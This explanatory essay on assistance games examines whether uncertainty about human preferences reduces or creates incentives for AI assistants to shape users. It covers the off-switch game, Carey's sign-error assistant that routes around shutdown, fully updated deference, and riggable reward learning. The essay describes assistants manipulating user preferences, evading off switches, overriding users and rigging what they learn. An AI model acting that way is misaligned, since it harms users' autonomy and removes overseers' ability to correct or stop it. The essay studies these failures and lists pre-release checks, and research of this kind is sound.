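# Does making AI assistants uncertain about human preferences reduce or create incentives to shape users?

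## What a preference-uncertain assistant is and what counts as shaping its user

A preference-uncertain assistant is an AI system designed to serve a person without being told what that person wants. It starts with a range of guesses and revises them as it observes what the person says and does. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, proposed the design because people state their goals badly, and a capable machine that pursues a badly stated goal can do a lot of damage. But people's preferences also change, and an assistant they use every day may help change them.

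*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later asks it to forget this and order fast food. The assistant could hold her to the first request or follow the second. It could also have helped cause the change. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than endlessly encouraging her to eat vegetables. The trained assistant would soothe her, and Alice would end up with a bad diet and be truly content with it, though the Alice who made the first request would have been horrified. Would an assistant that treats her preferences as unknown have less reason to do this, or more?

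### The assistance game

A reward function represents what a person prefers by giving each outcome a number. The unknown preference parameter, θ, determines which reward function is the user's. For Alice, θ might have two possible values. Under "health first", a salad scores 8 and a burger 2, and under "taste first" the scores swap. The assistant's belief is a probability for each value, say 0.7 and 0.3. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action based on everything it has observed so far.

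Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined these pieces into a game between a human and a robot who receive identical payoffs. Chance first draws a starting situation and a value of θ. The human sees θ and the robot does not, though both know the odds of the draw. At each step both players observe the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. Both then collect whatever the human's reward function assigns. Formally the game is

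M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

where S is the set of world states, Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot, and T gives the probability of each next state once both have acted. Θ is the set of possible values of θ, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward. P₀ is the distribution of the starting pair (s₀, θ), and γ, a number from 0 to 1, discounts later rewards. An optimal pair of policies maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ).

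*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) treats cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, as an earlier name for the assistance game. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), called CIRL the simplest base case of a wider class. Either way, the game defines the assistant's uncertainty exactly. Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that if the human's policy stays fixed, finding the assistant's best reply is a single-agent planning problem with one hidden quantity. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot can forget everything else it has seen.

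Their office supplies example shows how the robot's belief about θ affects what it makes. The user's reward for p paperclips and q staples is θp + (1 − θ)q, so at θ = 1 only paperclips count. The user first makes two items, then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that θ is either 0.8 or 0.2 and that the robot initially considers both equally likely. Its average θ is 0.5, so 90 of one item is worth 45 in expectation and the mixed batch is worth 50. With this belief, the robot makes the mixed batch.

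Now the user makes two paperclips. To learn from this the robot needs a model of how people choose. A common one is the Boltzmann-rational user, who picks better options more often but errs more when options are close in value; in the simplest version the chance of each option is proportional to e raised to its reward. A user with θ = 0.8 then makes two paperclips with probability 0.54, and a user with θ = 0.2 does so with probability 0.16. Bayes' rule gives

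P(θ = 0.8 | two paperclips) = (0.5 × 0.54) / (0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.16) ≈ 0.77

The average θ rises to about 0.66, so 90 paperclips are worth about 60, and the robot switches to paperclips. If the user had made one of each, the odds would have stayed even, because that choice is equally likely under both values of θ.

The result is only as good as the model of the user. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence as a distinctive feature of assistance games, because the same action is different evidence under a different human policy. If a value of θ starts at probability zero, no update can raise it. More clicks will not teach a social network about regret if, as in the example Hadfield-Menell gave on AXRP, it measures how much people engage with the site but not how much they regret it.

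By contrast, an assistant whose designers have told it as a known fact that θ = 0.2 makes 90 staples whatever the user does. If θ is actually 0.8, those staples are worth 18 to the user, while 90 paperclips would be worth 72. The user's demonstration can't correct the mistake because the assistant treats θ as certain. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies this contrast to shutdown, showing that an agent that takes its reward function for granted has an incentive to disable its off switch, except in a special case.

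The uncertain assistant has a fixed aim, to maximise the human's reward, but it is uncertain what that reward is. For example, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for them, not to seek coffee for itself.

Users can exploit this. In the original game, θ may take any value from 0 to 1. A user at 0.52 does slightly better in the first round by making two paperclips (1.04) than by making one of each item (1.00). But a robot that expects straightforward behaviour would respond to two paperclips by making 90 more, worth 46.8 to the user, and to one of each by making a mixed batch worth 50. By making one of each, the user gives up 0.04 in the first round to gain 3.2 in the second. Steering does occur in assistance games, then, but in this example only the user does it, by influencing the assistant's belief.

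### What an assistant can change

Suppose that six months after her first request, Alice orders a burger through the assistant and gives it five stars. This could have happened in several ways. The assistant may have talked her out of caring about her health, changing θ itself. It may have told her, falsely, that the burger was low in salt, in which case she wants what she always wanted but is wrong about the food. Her ratings may have gone up because each delivery now comes with a compliment, while her wants and her opinion of burgers have not changed. Or the assistant may have done nothing to Alice, who had always allowed herself one burger a month, and only its estimate of her changed.

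A design can rule out some of these kinds of influence and leave others open. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's score depends on the user's true reward. By contrast, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly, and a rater whom the model has fooled still gives a high rating. This is a good argument that assistance games remove the incentive for the compliment and for the lie about salt, since a deceived Alice is eating something that her own reward function scores low. It does not cover the case in which θ, Alice's preferences, has changed, because the assistant has then produced real reward according to her new preferences.

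The argument has a limit even for beliefs. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that an optimal assistant which shares the user's goals must sometimes choose an action that gives the user less information than an otherwise identical one. The paper distinguishes this from deception because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate but vaguer probabilities, though most users of real software do not know its policy.

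Behaviour alone seldom shows whether a person's beliefs or preferences have changed. Carroll and colleagues point out that methods that infer preferences from behaviour can mistake a weak chess player for someone trying to lose. They therefore let θ stand for a person's whole "cognitive state", including beliefs and emotions, though they accept that a pure change of belief should generally not count as a change of reward. This makes their model more general, but a shift in θ no longer shows whether Alice changed her beliefs about her health or her taste for burgers.

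### Influence, manipulation and incentive

Alice might have gone back to fast food without the assistant, so a claim of influence needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use as their baseline the path a person's reward function would have taken if the assistant had done nothing. They say a policy influences the user's reward if it produces a different distribution over such paths. If Alice has a 30 per cent chance of dropping her health goal within a year when left alone, and a 60 per cent chance with the assistant, the assistant has influenced her. The same test works for beliefs and reports.

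Doing nothing is an awkward baseline for some products. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) allows others, such as a human tutor for educational software, and measures influence by how much preferences under the assistant's policy differ from preferences under the baseline. A designer can then cap the amount of influence.

Manipulation is a narrower category. It is influence that works by deception, pressure or exploiting weaknesses, and that the user would reject if they understood it. An assistant that explains Alice's blood tests to her, and so strengthens her resolve, influences her without manipulating her. For a tutor or a therapy chatbot, influence may be most of what the customer is paying for. The mathematics alone cannot distinguish manipulation from other influence. Carroll and colleagues constructed two cases with identical numbers. In one, a system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist,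 and in the other, a fitness app nudges a tired Diana into exercising. Most people will object more to the first, but nothing in the formal description explains why.

Under their definition, an objective creates an influence incentive when every best policy for it changes the user's preferences from what they would have been if left undisturbed. If one best policy leaves Alice's 30 per cent where it was, the objective creates no influence incentive, even if an equally good policy doubles the figure. A design can therefore pass this test and still be released with the policy that doubles it. The definition also covers side effects, so an incentive in this sense doesn't imply that the assistant plans or intends to change the user's preferences.

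An assistant's incentives are not enough to predict what it will do once trained. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in the block-building video game Minecraft, in which θ is the blueprint of a house and has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values. Their simulated human sees the blueprint and the assistant does not. The assistant is rewarded for helping, but one trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, gave no measurable help. The human needed 203 building actions with it and 200 alone. AssistanceZero, their own algorithm, learns to predict the goal separately from acting on it. With that assistant the human needed 158 actions, and the assistant built 27 per cent of the house. Both assistants had the same incentives. By the same reasoning, an assistant may have a strong incentive to shape Alice and never learn how, or may shape her by accident without any incentive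 to do so.

### The preference that never changes

The definition of CIRL describes the reward parameters, θ, as "static". θ is drawn at random once, at the start, and the transition rule T changes only the state of the world. Emmons and colleagues also use the word "static" in their version. No policy of the assistant can therefore change what the user wants. This follows from the model, so it would be true even of an assistant with terrible motives. In the office game, a user at θ = 0.8 gets 72 from the best batch, and a user at θ = 1 would get 90. A robot whose score followed the user's new preference would gain 18 by raising the user's preference for paperclips from 0.8 to 1, but no action in the game can change θ.

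Asked on AXRP about the assumption that the user knows θ and that θ stays constant, Hadfield-Menell called the model wrong but perhaps useful, and offered two readings of θ. It could be something like a welfare function in moral philosophy, the standard for what a person would want from the system overall. That might well be constant, but then it is no longer reasonable to suppose that the person knows it from the start. Or θ could be closer to how someone feels from day to day, which people roughly know but which changes. Neither reading satisfies both parts of the assumption.

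Later work has loosened this assumption only a little. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets θ vary between rounds but fixes the whole sequence before play begins, so the assistant still cannot affect it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds a similar assumption in personalised assistants, which take the preferences they currently infer as their target.

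The assumption that θ is fixed does no harm for a Minecraft house, since the blueprint stays the same until the game ends. With Alice, it makes the assistant mistake a change in her preferences for new information about preferences she already had. Suppose the assistant starts with probability 0.9 on "health first" and expects a fast-food request on 10 per cent of occasions from a health-first user and on 60 per cent from a taste-first one. After three such requests in a row, its belief in "health first" is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.0216), or 0.04. The figure would be the same if the assistant had itself worn down her concern for health in the meantime, because with θ fixed there is no variable in which to record that change.

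A designer can therefore order the checks so that they relax one assumption at a time. The designer first holds θ fixed, assumes the assistant learns honestly, and checks whether uncertainty makes it defer when the user objects. If it does, the next checks are whether the assistant's own actions can bias what it learns and whether its questions can become a way of influencing the user. Only then does it make sense to let θ change and calculate what the assistant would gain by changing it. For that calculation, the designer must choose whether to score by Alice's early or late preferences, and this choice limits which changes to the objective could remove the incentive. Finally, a deployed chatbot may have no belief over θ, in which case the earlier answers do not transfer to it and the designer has to test its behaviour directly.

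## Checking whether uncertainty makes the assistant defer to the user

*The Off-Switch Game* studies deference using a model in which a robot can take an action, announce the action and let the human switch the robot off, or switch itself off. For example, an assistant considering replacing Alice's usual grocery order with a low-salt one could place the new order immediately, show it to her and wait for an answer, or drop the idea. The human knows u, the value of the action to her, while the robot has only a belief about u. Both receive u if the action goes ahead and 0 if it does not.

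### What the user's answer is worth

If the robot acts at once, it expects E[u], the average of u under its belief. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it waits, a rational human lets the action through when u is positive and stops it when u is negative, so the payoff is u or 0, whichever is larger. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(u, 0)]. Since max(u, 0) is never below u and never below 0, its average can't be below either average:

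E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

So deferring to a rational human is never worse than not deferring, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative. Even a robot that is 99 per cent sure of its plan gains a little by deferring.

Suppose the low-salt order is worth +4 to Alice under "health first" and −2 under "taste first", and the assistant considers the two equally likely. Placing the order is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1. Asking her is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, because she would refuse the order if she puts taste first. The difference of 1 is the value of information, the amount by which an observation improves a decision on average. A free observation can't make a decision worse on average if the decision-maker uses it properly, and the off-switch result is a special case of this theorem.

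Alice's answer is informative only because it depends on u. If lightning stopped the assistant half the time, regardless of its plan's value, waiting would be worth half of E[u], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. The assistant therefore has a reason not to corrupt her answer. Flattering Alice into approving everything would reduce the value of asking, by the assistant's own objective, from 2 to 1, the same as not asking. Frightening her into refusing everything would reduce it to 0.

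This is the strongest argument that uncertainty protects against manipulation, because Alice's honest answers are more useful to the assistant than convenient ones. Like the earlier argument about deception, it applies to Alice's reports and beliefs but not to changes in θ itself.

### Users who make mistakes

Real users sometimes approve bad plans and reject good ones. If Alice answers wrongly with probability p, the assistant collects the +4 only when she correctly approves, and suffers the −2 when she wrongly approves:

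0.5 × 4(1 − p) − 0.5 × 2p = 2 − 3p

At p = 1/3 this equals 1, the value of acting without asking. If she errs more often than that, the assistant does better by placing the order itself.

The threshold falls as the assistant becomes more confident. If it assigns probability q to the good case, asking beats acting only when p is below (1 − q)/(1 + q), which is one third at q = 0.5 but about 5 per cent at q = 0.9. A user who is wrong one time in ten can therefore block the action when the assistant is unsure, but once it is 90 per cent sure, it acts without asking the same user.

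*The Off-Switch Game* gives a general version of this trade-off for a robot whose belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π′ measures how much more likely the human is to approve as u rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty and a more discerning human raise Δ, and a stronger opinion about the plan lowers it. The paper's example of a negative Δ is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

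A designer could try to protect deference by making the assistant less sure than its evidence warrants. In the paper's simulations, this strengthened the incentive to wait, but past a point it reduced the value the robot produced, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. Questions also take up the user's time. If each question lowers the value to Alice by 0.5, the threshold in the grocery example drops from one third to one sixth. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that when messages reduce utility, an assistant with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational user.

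*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a human who gives an order each round and a robot that uses all the orders so far to estimate θ before deciding whether to obey. The paper proves that the best robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. When the human makes mistakes, a robot that acts on its average estimate of θ does at least as well as one that always obeys, and it can do better only by sometimes disobeying. In simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were optimal. Its eventual advantage over an always-obedient robot was larger when the human was less rational, but grew more slowly because her orders were noisier evidence of θ.

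They take this as an argument against blind obedience. If the model is right, the robot disobeys Alice only when obeying would give her less of what she wants. But the same reasoning can lead an assistant to override a sincere change of mind. Suppose the assistant is 99 per cent sure of "health first" and expects fast-food requests at the same rates as in the earlier example. After one request for a burger, it is still 94 per cent sure of "health first", so it will treat the request as a slip and, if it can, send a salad instead.

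### A wrong model of the user

Milli and colleagues also gave the robot the wrong list of features the human cares about. With irrelevant features added, the robot was more obedient than with the correct list, and it still did better than a blindly obedient robot. With features missing, it was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than a robot that just followed orders. If Alice orders a burger because her brother is visiting, and the model has variables for salt and price but none for company, the assistant can only explain the order as taste or a mistake. Milli and colleagues recommend including too many features rather than too few.

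They also proposed a test for whether the robot's model is missing something. A robot that fits θ by maximum likelihood, choosing the value under which the orders it has seen are most probable, should almost always agree with the first order. So the robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks for each order whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to take the ordered action. If it often would not, the model is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying.

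An error elsewhere in the program can stop uncertainty from making the assistant defer. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built a game in which the assistant chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The risky action is therefore worth 2 or −50. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has got a sign wrong and the assistant calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than the safe action's 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 per cent of games, which contributes −2.5 to the average value. Since no game is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the human does.

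The faulty assistant is uncertain about θ and learns from orders, but it is certain of the formula that turns θ into a reward, and that formula is wrong. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the assistant expects a reward of 54 from continuing. When Carey hard-coded obedience to the switch, the human could order the safe action, shut down any assistant that did something else, and get an average reward of 0.9. But when the faulty assistant could reach its goal by a route that avoided the switch, it took that route. Carey also tried rewarding the assistant for shutting down. A large reward made the version with the correct formula shut down as well, and a reward equal to what the assistant would otherwise have earned failed if avoiding the switch brought even a trivial benefit.

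None of this contradicts the theorems, which assume that the assistant's beliefs about θ are correct given its evidence. Carey objects that people want an off switch for when such assumptions fail. The trial period in Milli and colleagues' test would not catch every failure either. If the program records a good action and a bad one under the same name, it will predict the human's orders perfectly and then carry out the bad action.

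Several replies keep the stop command separate from what the assistant learns. Carey recommends a small module, simple enough to verify, that can override the rest of the system and that the system has no incentive to remove. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) specifies a small set of utilities by hand and proves that, in an adapted off-switch game, they guarantee corrigibility, meaning that the agent accepts correction and shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues rank outcomes first by whether the assistant obeyed the shutdown instruction and use the value of the task only to break ties, so no amount of useful work can outweigh disobedience. These precautions are sensible for shutdown, but they will not settle an ordinary disagreement about groceries, where the assistant still has to rely on its model of Alice.

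### An assistant that has finished learning

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the only source of information about u. The paper acknowledges that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats the lack of other sources as a condition for deference, along with calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

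Suppose the assistant can work out θ exactly by reading Alice's old receipts, which reduces the payoff by c. Reading them and then choosing correctly is worth 2 − c, while asking Alice is worth 1.7 if she errs one time in ten. If c is less than 0.3, the assistant should read the receipts and not ask. Once it knows that the order is worth +4, asking her lowers the expected value to 3.6, because her answer can't improve the decision and may be wrong.

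*Problem of fully updated deference*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, develops this into a general objection. An AI that defers because humans know something about its goal would usually do better by extracting that knowledge from them and then pursuing the goal itself. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now, before it has learned anything. If designers make the uncertainty impossible to resolve, human behaviour carries no information about the goal, so the AI has no reason to defer to it and would instead maximise the average over the goals that remain possible.

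Losing her veto does Alice little harm if the assistant has learned her real preferences, but it is dangerous if the assistant has settled on something else. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is certain humans want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. It asks for their favourite colour and then goes ahead with filling the universe with paperclips.

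The essay also prints an exchange between Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Russell replied that nobody should build in such a prior. He argued that an assistant that starts with weak, broad beliefs would act cautiously, ask permission and observe more. Refusing shutdown to keep observing is itself an action, so the assistant should ask the human first unless the refusal is guaranteed to be harmless. The prior also doesn't have to contain the exact true reward function. If the nearest available one gives people 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, they are probably far better off than they would be without help.

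Yudkowsky answered that the AI stops investigating when it expects no further useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expected that any learning rule people currently know how to state would end up far from human values. According to the essay, Yudkowsky's argument works if the AI can end up with a wrong model that nothing will correct, and Russell's works if it can't.

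Carey's sign error is a small example of a mistake in a model that nothing corrects. It shows that such mistakes can happen, but not that most carefully built priors would fail in the same way. A designer who can't rule one out shouldn't rely on uncertainty alone to keep the assistant correctable. The analysis so far also assumes that the assistant cannot steer the evidence towards a conclusion it prefers, which the next check examines.

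### When the user and the assistant know different things

The original game gives the human all the relevant information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, AAAI 2025) gives each side private observations instead. It proves that the best joint plan can then have the assistant act without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

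In one of their examples a user wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, with equal probability. The assistant has written code of type A or type B, also equally likely, and only it can see which. Leaving the code unrun pays 0, and running it pays:

| User's version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of her version number, the best plan is for the assistant always to ask and for her to approve only on 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, she should approve A and refuse B on 1.0, and do the reverse on 1.1, but she can't tell which type she has from a request for permission alone. The best plan is then for the assistant to run type A without asking and ask only about type B, so that she can infer the type from being asked. She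 refuses on 1.0 and approves on the other two versions, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. If the assistant still asked every time, the average could be at most 7/6. Giving the user more information therefore makes her better off, but the assistant asks her half as often.

Garber and colleagues proved that giving the assistant less information can also make it ask the user less often, as can letting it send the user a short message. Fixes such as giving the user better instruments or the assistant less data may therefore backfire. At least one optimal plan has the assistant always defer if the user knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, or if the assistant can report everything it has observed. A report only helps if it is complete, and an assistant may have reasons to hide information, which is a problem for the check on questions.

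These plans give the user the highest average payoff by construction, but the paper argues that the payoff function may leave out part of what she cares about. It leaves open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. A drop in the number of questions is weak evidence on its own, since either better coordination or an overconfident assistant can cause it.

### Preferences that do not rank every option

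So far Alice has put either health or taste first, and the assistant has only had to find out which. But she may care about both and have no fixed rate for trading one against the other. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to assistance games on the ground that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one.

Benavoli and colleagues analysed how this affects deference. Suppose Alice rates a salad 8 for health and 2 for taste, and a burger 2 for health and 8 for taste, as in the original example. To choose between them, she has to weigh health against taste. If she gives health a weight of 0.55, the salad wins by 5.3 to 4.7, and if she gives it 0.45, the burger wins by the same margin. Small day-to-day changes in how much she values health can therefore change her choice. She is consistent when one meal is better on both counts, but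 an assistant that assumes she has a single utility function will conclude that she makes random errors, and makes more of them when health and taste conflict more sharply.

An assistant that is certain about its user's preferences but thinks the user makes mistakes never defers, for the same reason as in the grocery example. In the authors' 1,000 simulated games, an assistant that kept only its best estimate of the user's utility from 30 noisy choices never found it best to defer. The authors argue that uncertainty is therefore necessary but not enough, and that the assistant must also let people say that they can't rank two options. It then learns several utilities and treats one option as better only when it wins the relevant comparison across them. Under these rules, no alternative is better than deferring to a rational user.

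This result is weaker than the original theorem. Deferring is never worse than an alternative, but it isn't necessarily better when the options are incomparable, so the designer still has to decide what the assistant does in those cases. The argument does identify an easy mistake in data collection. Developers usually require people to pick one of two answers, which makes ambivalence look like error and gives the assistant a reason to trust them less. Garber and colleagues showed that the guarantee also fails when the user and assistant hold different beliefs about the world, a problem that Benavoli and colleagues leave to future work.

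### Signs that the check has failed

A designer can look for most of these failures before release, using test users and copies of the assistant:

- Objections do not move the assistant's estimate of θ, even when a tester repeats them and gives reasons. Its prior has probably excluded the explanation.
- Users approve planted bad proposals too often. Planting proposals of known value gives an estimate of p, which the designer can compare with the threshold at the assistant's usual level of confidence.
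- Estimates fitted to single orders often disagree with those orders, which in Milli and colleagues' test points to missing features.
- The assistant overrides users more as its confidence grows, while its predictions of their choices have stopped improving.
- It asks less after gaining access to receipts or messages, or delays a stop request until it has looked something up.
- A copy with a deliberate sign error in its reward ignores the stop command or finds a way around it. The command then depends on the part of the system it is supposed to guard against.
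- The interface offers no way to say "I can't choose between these", and the assistant counts inconsistent answers as mistakes.

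## Checking whether the assistant can steer what it learns

In the off-switch game, the assistant had no reason to flatter Alice into approving an order, because it needed her honest answer. Other designs lack this protection. *Rigged reward learning* describes a household robot that can tidy or cook. Its owner uses a switch to choose which task earns it reward. Cooking brings a higher expected reward than tidying, so the robot can expect the most reward if it sets the switch to "cook" or manipulates its owner into doing so.

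*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies the general problem of an assistant that learns its reward function while already trying to maximise it. The assistant's actions affect the evidence it learns from, and its final score depends on which reward function it ends up with. If one reward function is easier to satisfy than the others, the assistant has a reason to push the learning towards it. Learning only from old recordings would prevent this, but would also prevent the assistant from asking questions.

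### A child who asks a parent

The running example is a child who can't decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. The banker reward function, R_B, gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function, R_D, gives 1, on the assumption that success is easier in banking. The child represents the assistant, and the parents represent its users.

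A history h is the full record of what the assistant did and observed. "MB", for instance, means that the child asked the mother and she said "banker". A learning process ρ gives each reward function R a probability, P(R | h, ρ), once the history is complete. For the child, P(R_B | MB, ρ) = 1. An environment μ describes how the world would respond to each action, which here means what each parent would say. The assistant has a prior ξ over environments, and with policy π it expects to score

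V = Σₕ P(h | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h)

This formula evaluates each history using the reward functions the assistant learns in that history. The policy can therefore raise V by improving what happens or by changing which reward functions the assistant learns.

To isolate the change of standard, let e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R, the average of the reward functions still possible at the end of a history. A learning process is unriggable if the expected value of this average,

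Σₕ P(h | hₘ, π, ξ) e(h)

is the same for every policy π, starting from any partial history hₘ. Otherwise it is riggable. Uninfluenceability is a stronger property. It requires a rule η that assigns reward functions to environments, so that the assistant learns about R only by learning which environment it is in:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

The child's rule, "believe the parent you asked", can be any of these, depending on what the child expects the parents to say:

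| The child's prior | Expected reward function after asking the mother | After asking the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with even odds on each career | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent answers independently, with even odds | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | R_B | R_D | riggable |

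If the parents agree, their shared opinion exists before the child asks, and either parent will reveal it.

If the parents answer independently, the child can't push the average either way, but no fact about the world corresponds to the right career. In one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". Hearing the mother's answer makes the child certain of R_B, and hearing the father's makes the child certain of R_D. This environment is still possible after either answer, so η would have to assign it both R_B and R_D, which no rule can do.

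If the child already knows how its parents disagree, it can choose its reward function by choosing which parent to ask, so it asks the one whose answer lets it earn a reward of 10 rather than 1. To tell whether an assistant can rig an update rule, a designer therefore has to know what the assistant can predict about its sources as well as how the rule is coded.

### Why the assistant cannot steer its learning about a fixed fact

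Bayesian learning about a fixed θ is uninfluenceable, because θ is one of the facts that make up the environment. The proof uses a basic property of Bayes' rule: before an observation, the expected value of the updated belief equals the current belief. This holds whatever the policy:

Σₕ P(h | π, ξ) P(μ | h, ξ) = P(μ | ξ)

Substituting the definition of uninfluenceability into the expected reward function gives Σ_μ P(μ | ξ) Σ_R P(R | η, μ) R. This expression doesn't depend on the policy π, so every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

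Suppose the assistant gives "health first" a probability of 0.7 and shows Alice a plain menu. As before, a health-first Alice picks the burger 10 per cent of the time and a taste-first Alice 60 per cent. The assistant therefore gives the salad a probability of 0.75 and the burger 0.25. Seeing her pick the salad would raise its belief in "health first" to 0.84, and seeing her pick the burger would lower it to 0.28. Its expected belief after she chooses is 0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.28 = 0.70.

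Now the assistant puts a large photograph of the burger at the top of the menu, which raises the chance that Alice orders it to 40 per cent if she puts health first and 90 per cent if she puts taste first. A burger order is now weaker evidence that she puts taste first, and lowers the assistant's belief that she puts health first only to 0.51. A salad order is stronger evidence that she puts health first, and raises that belief to 0.93. The average of the two beliefs, weighted by the probability of each order, is still 0.70.

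This works only if the assistant accounts for the effect of its own photograph. Suppose the part of the program that estimates θ keeps using the rates for the plain menu, while the part that plans the menus has learned the photograph's effect. The average belief then falls to 0.55 × 0.28 + 0.45 × 0.84 = 0.53. The process is now riggable, and if burgers are easier to get right than salads, the planner has an incentive to use the photograph.

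Rounding can cause the same trouble. Suppose the program treats a preference as settled once its probability reaches 0.99. An assistant that assigns 0.98 to "health first" but finds burgers easier then has a reason to avoid the next question, because the answer might commit it to salads.

A rule is also riggable if it defines the goal as whatever the user later says, when it should treat those words as evidence about the goal. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an assistant told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can only find out what was written, but one told to maximise whatever function the envelope contains in an hour's time can write its own. Similarly, if designers define the goal as whatever Alice says at a review on Friday, there is no θ to discover, and the assistant can spend the week influencing what she will say.

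An uninfluenceable process can still return a bad goal. If a process always returns "maximise Alice's star ratings", nothing the assistant does can change that goal, but the assistant still has a reason to send compliments with her meals.

### Giving up reward under every goal

A riggable process can make an assistant choose an action that is worse by every standard it is considering. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother costs 1 point under either reward function:

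| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score under the banker reward function | 9 | 10 |
| Score under the doctor reward function | 0 | 1 |
| Reward function the child learns | banker | doctor |
| Score the child expects | 9 | 1 |

Asking the father scores 1 point more than asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks the mother, because it compares 9 points for asking her under one standard with 1 point for asking him under the other.

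Armstrong and colleagues say a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if some other policy is guaranteed to do better under every reward function the learning process could return. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. The best policy for a riggable process doesn't always do it either, but they prove that a process is riggable if and only if some affine relabelling of its reward functions makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another, and it is affine if it preserves weighted averages.

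Subtracting 1 for asking the mother is a relabelling of this kind. Without the penalty, rigging didn't lower the child's score under either reward function, because asking either parent led to the same scores. A riggable assistant can therefore look harmless in one test but sacrifice reward after a small change in penalties.

Stuart Armstrong, the paper's lead author, had made a similar argument in an earlier post, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*. In a comment on it, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah illustrated the problem with an assistant deciding whether to give its user heroin. The designers have set the rewards so that asking permission always scores higher than acting without it. If the assistant gives the drug, it will see the user's ecstasy and learn a reward function that assigns 5 points to giving heroin and 7 to asking. If it asks, the user will refuse, and it will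 learn one that assigns −1 to giving and 1 to asking. Both functions score asking 2 points higher, but the assistant expects 5 points if it gives the heroin and only 1 if it asks, so it gives the heroin without asking.

Shah wondered whether the assistant could choose each action using its current estimate of the reward function and update the estimate only after seeing the result. Armstrong replied that the estimate still depends on the assistant's own actions. Arbital, an archived collection of explanatory articles, describes another problem with this fix. Suppose a delivery robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the user wants a parcel at home and a 40 per cent chance that they want it at the office. A correct delivery scores 1 and a wrong one 0. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch, and the user would redirect the robot if it were going to the wrong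 place. If the robot plans ahead and judges the result by its current best guess, "home", it expects 1 from avoiding the restaurant but only 0.6 from passing it, because the user might send it to the office. It would therefore accept a detour that lowers its score by up to 0.4. For the user, passing the restaurant is worth 1 and avoiding it is worth 0.6, before any deduction for the detour.

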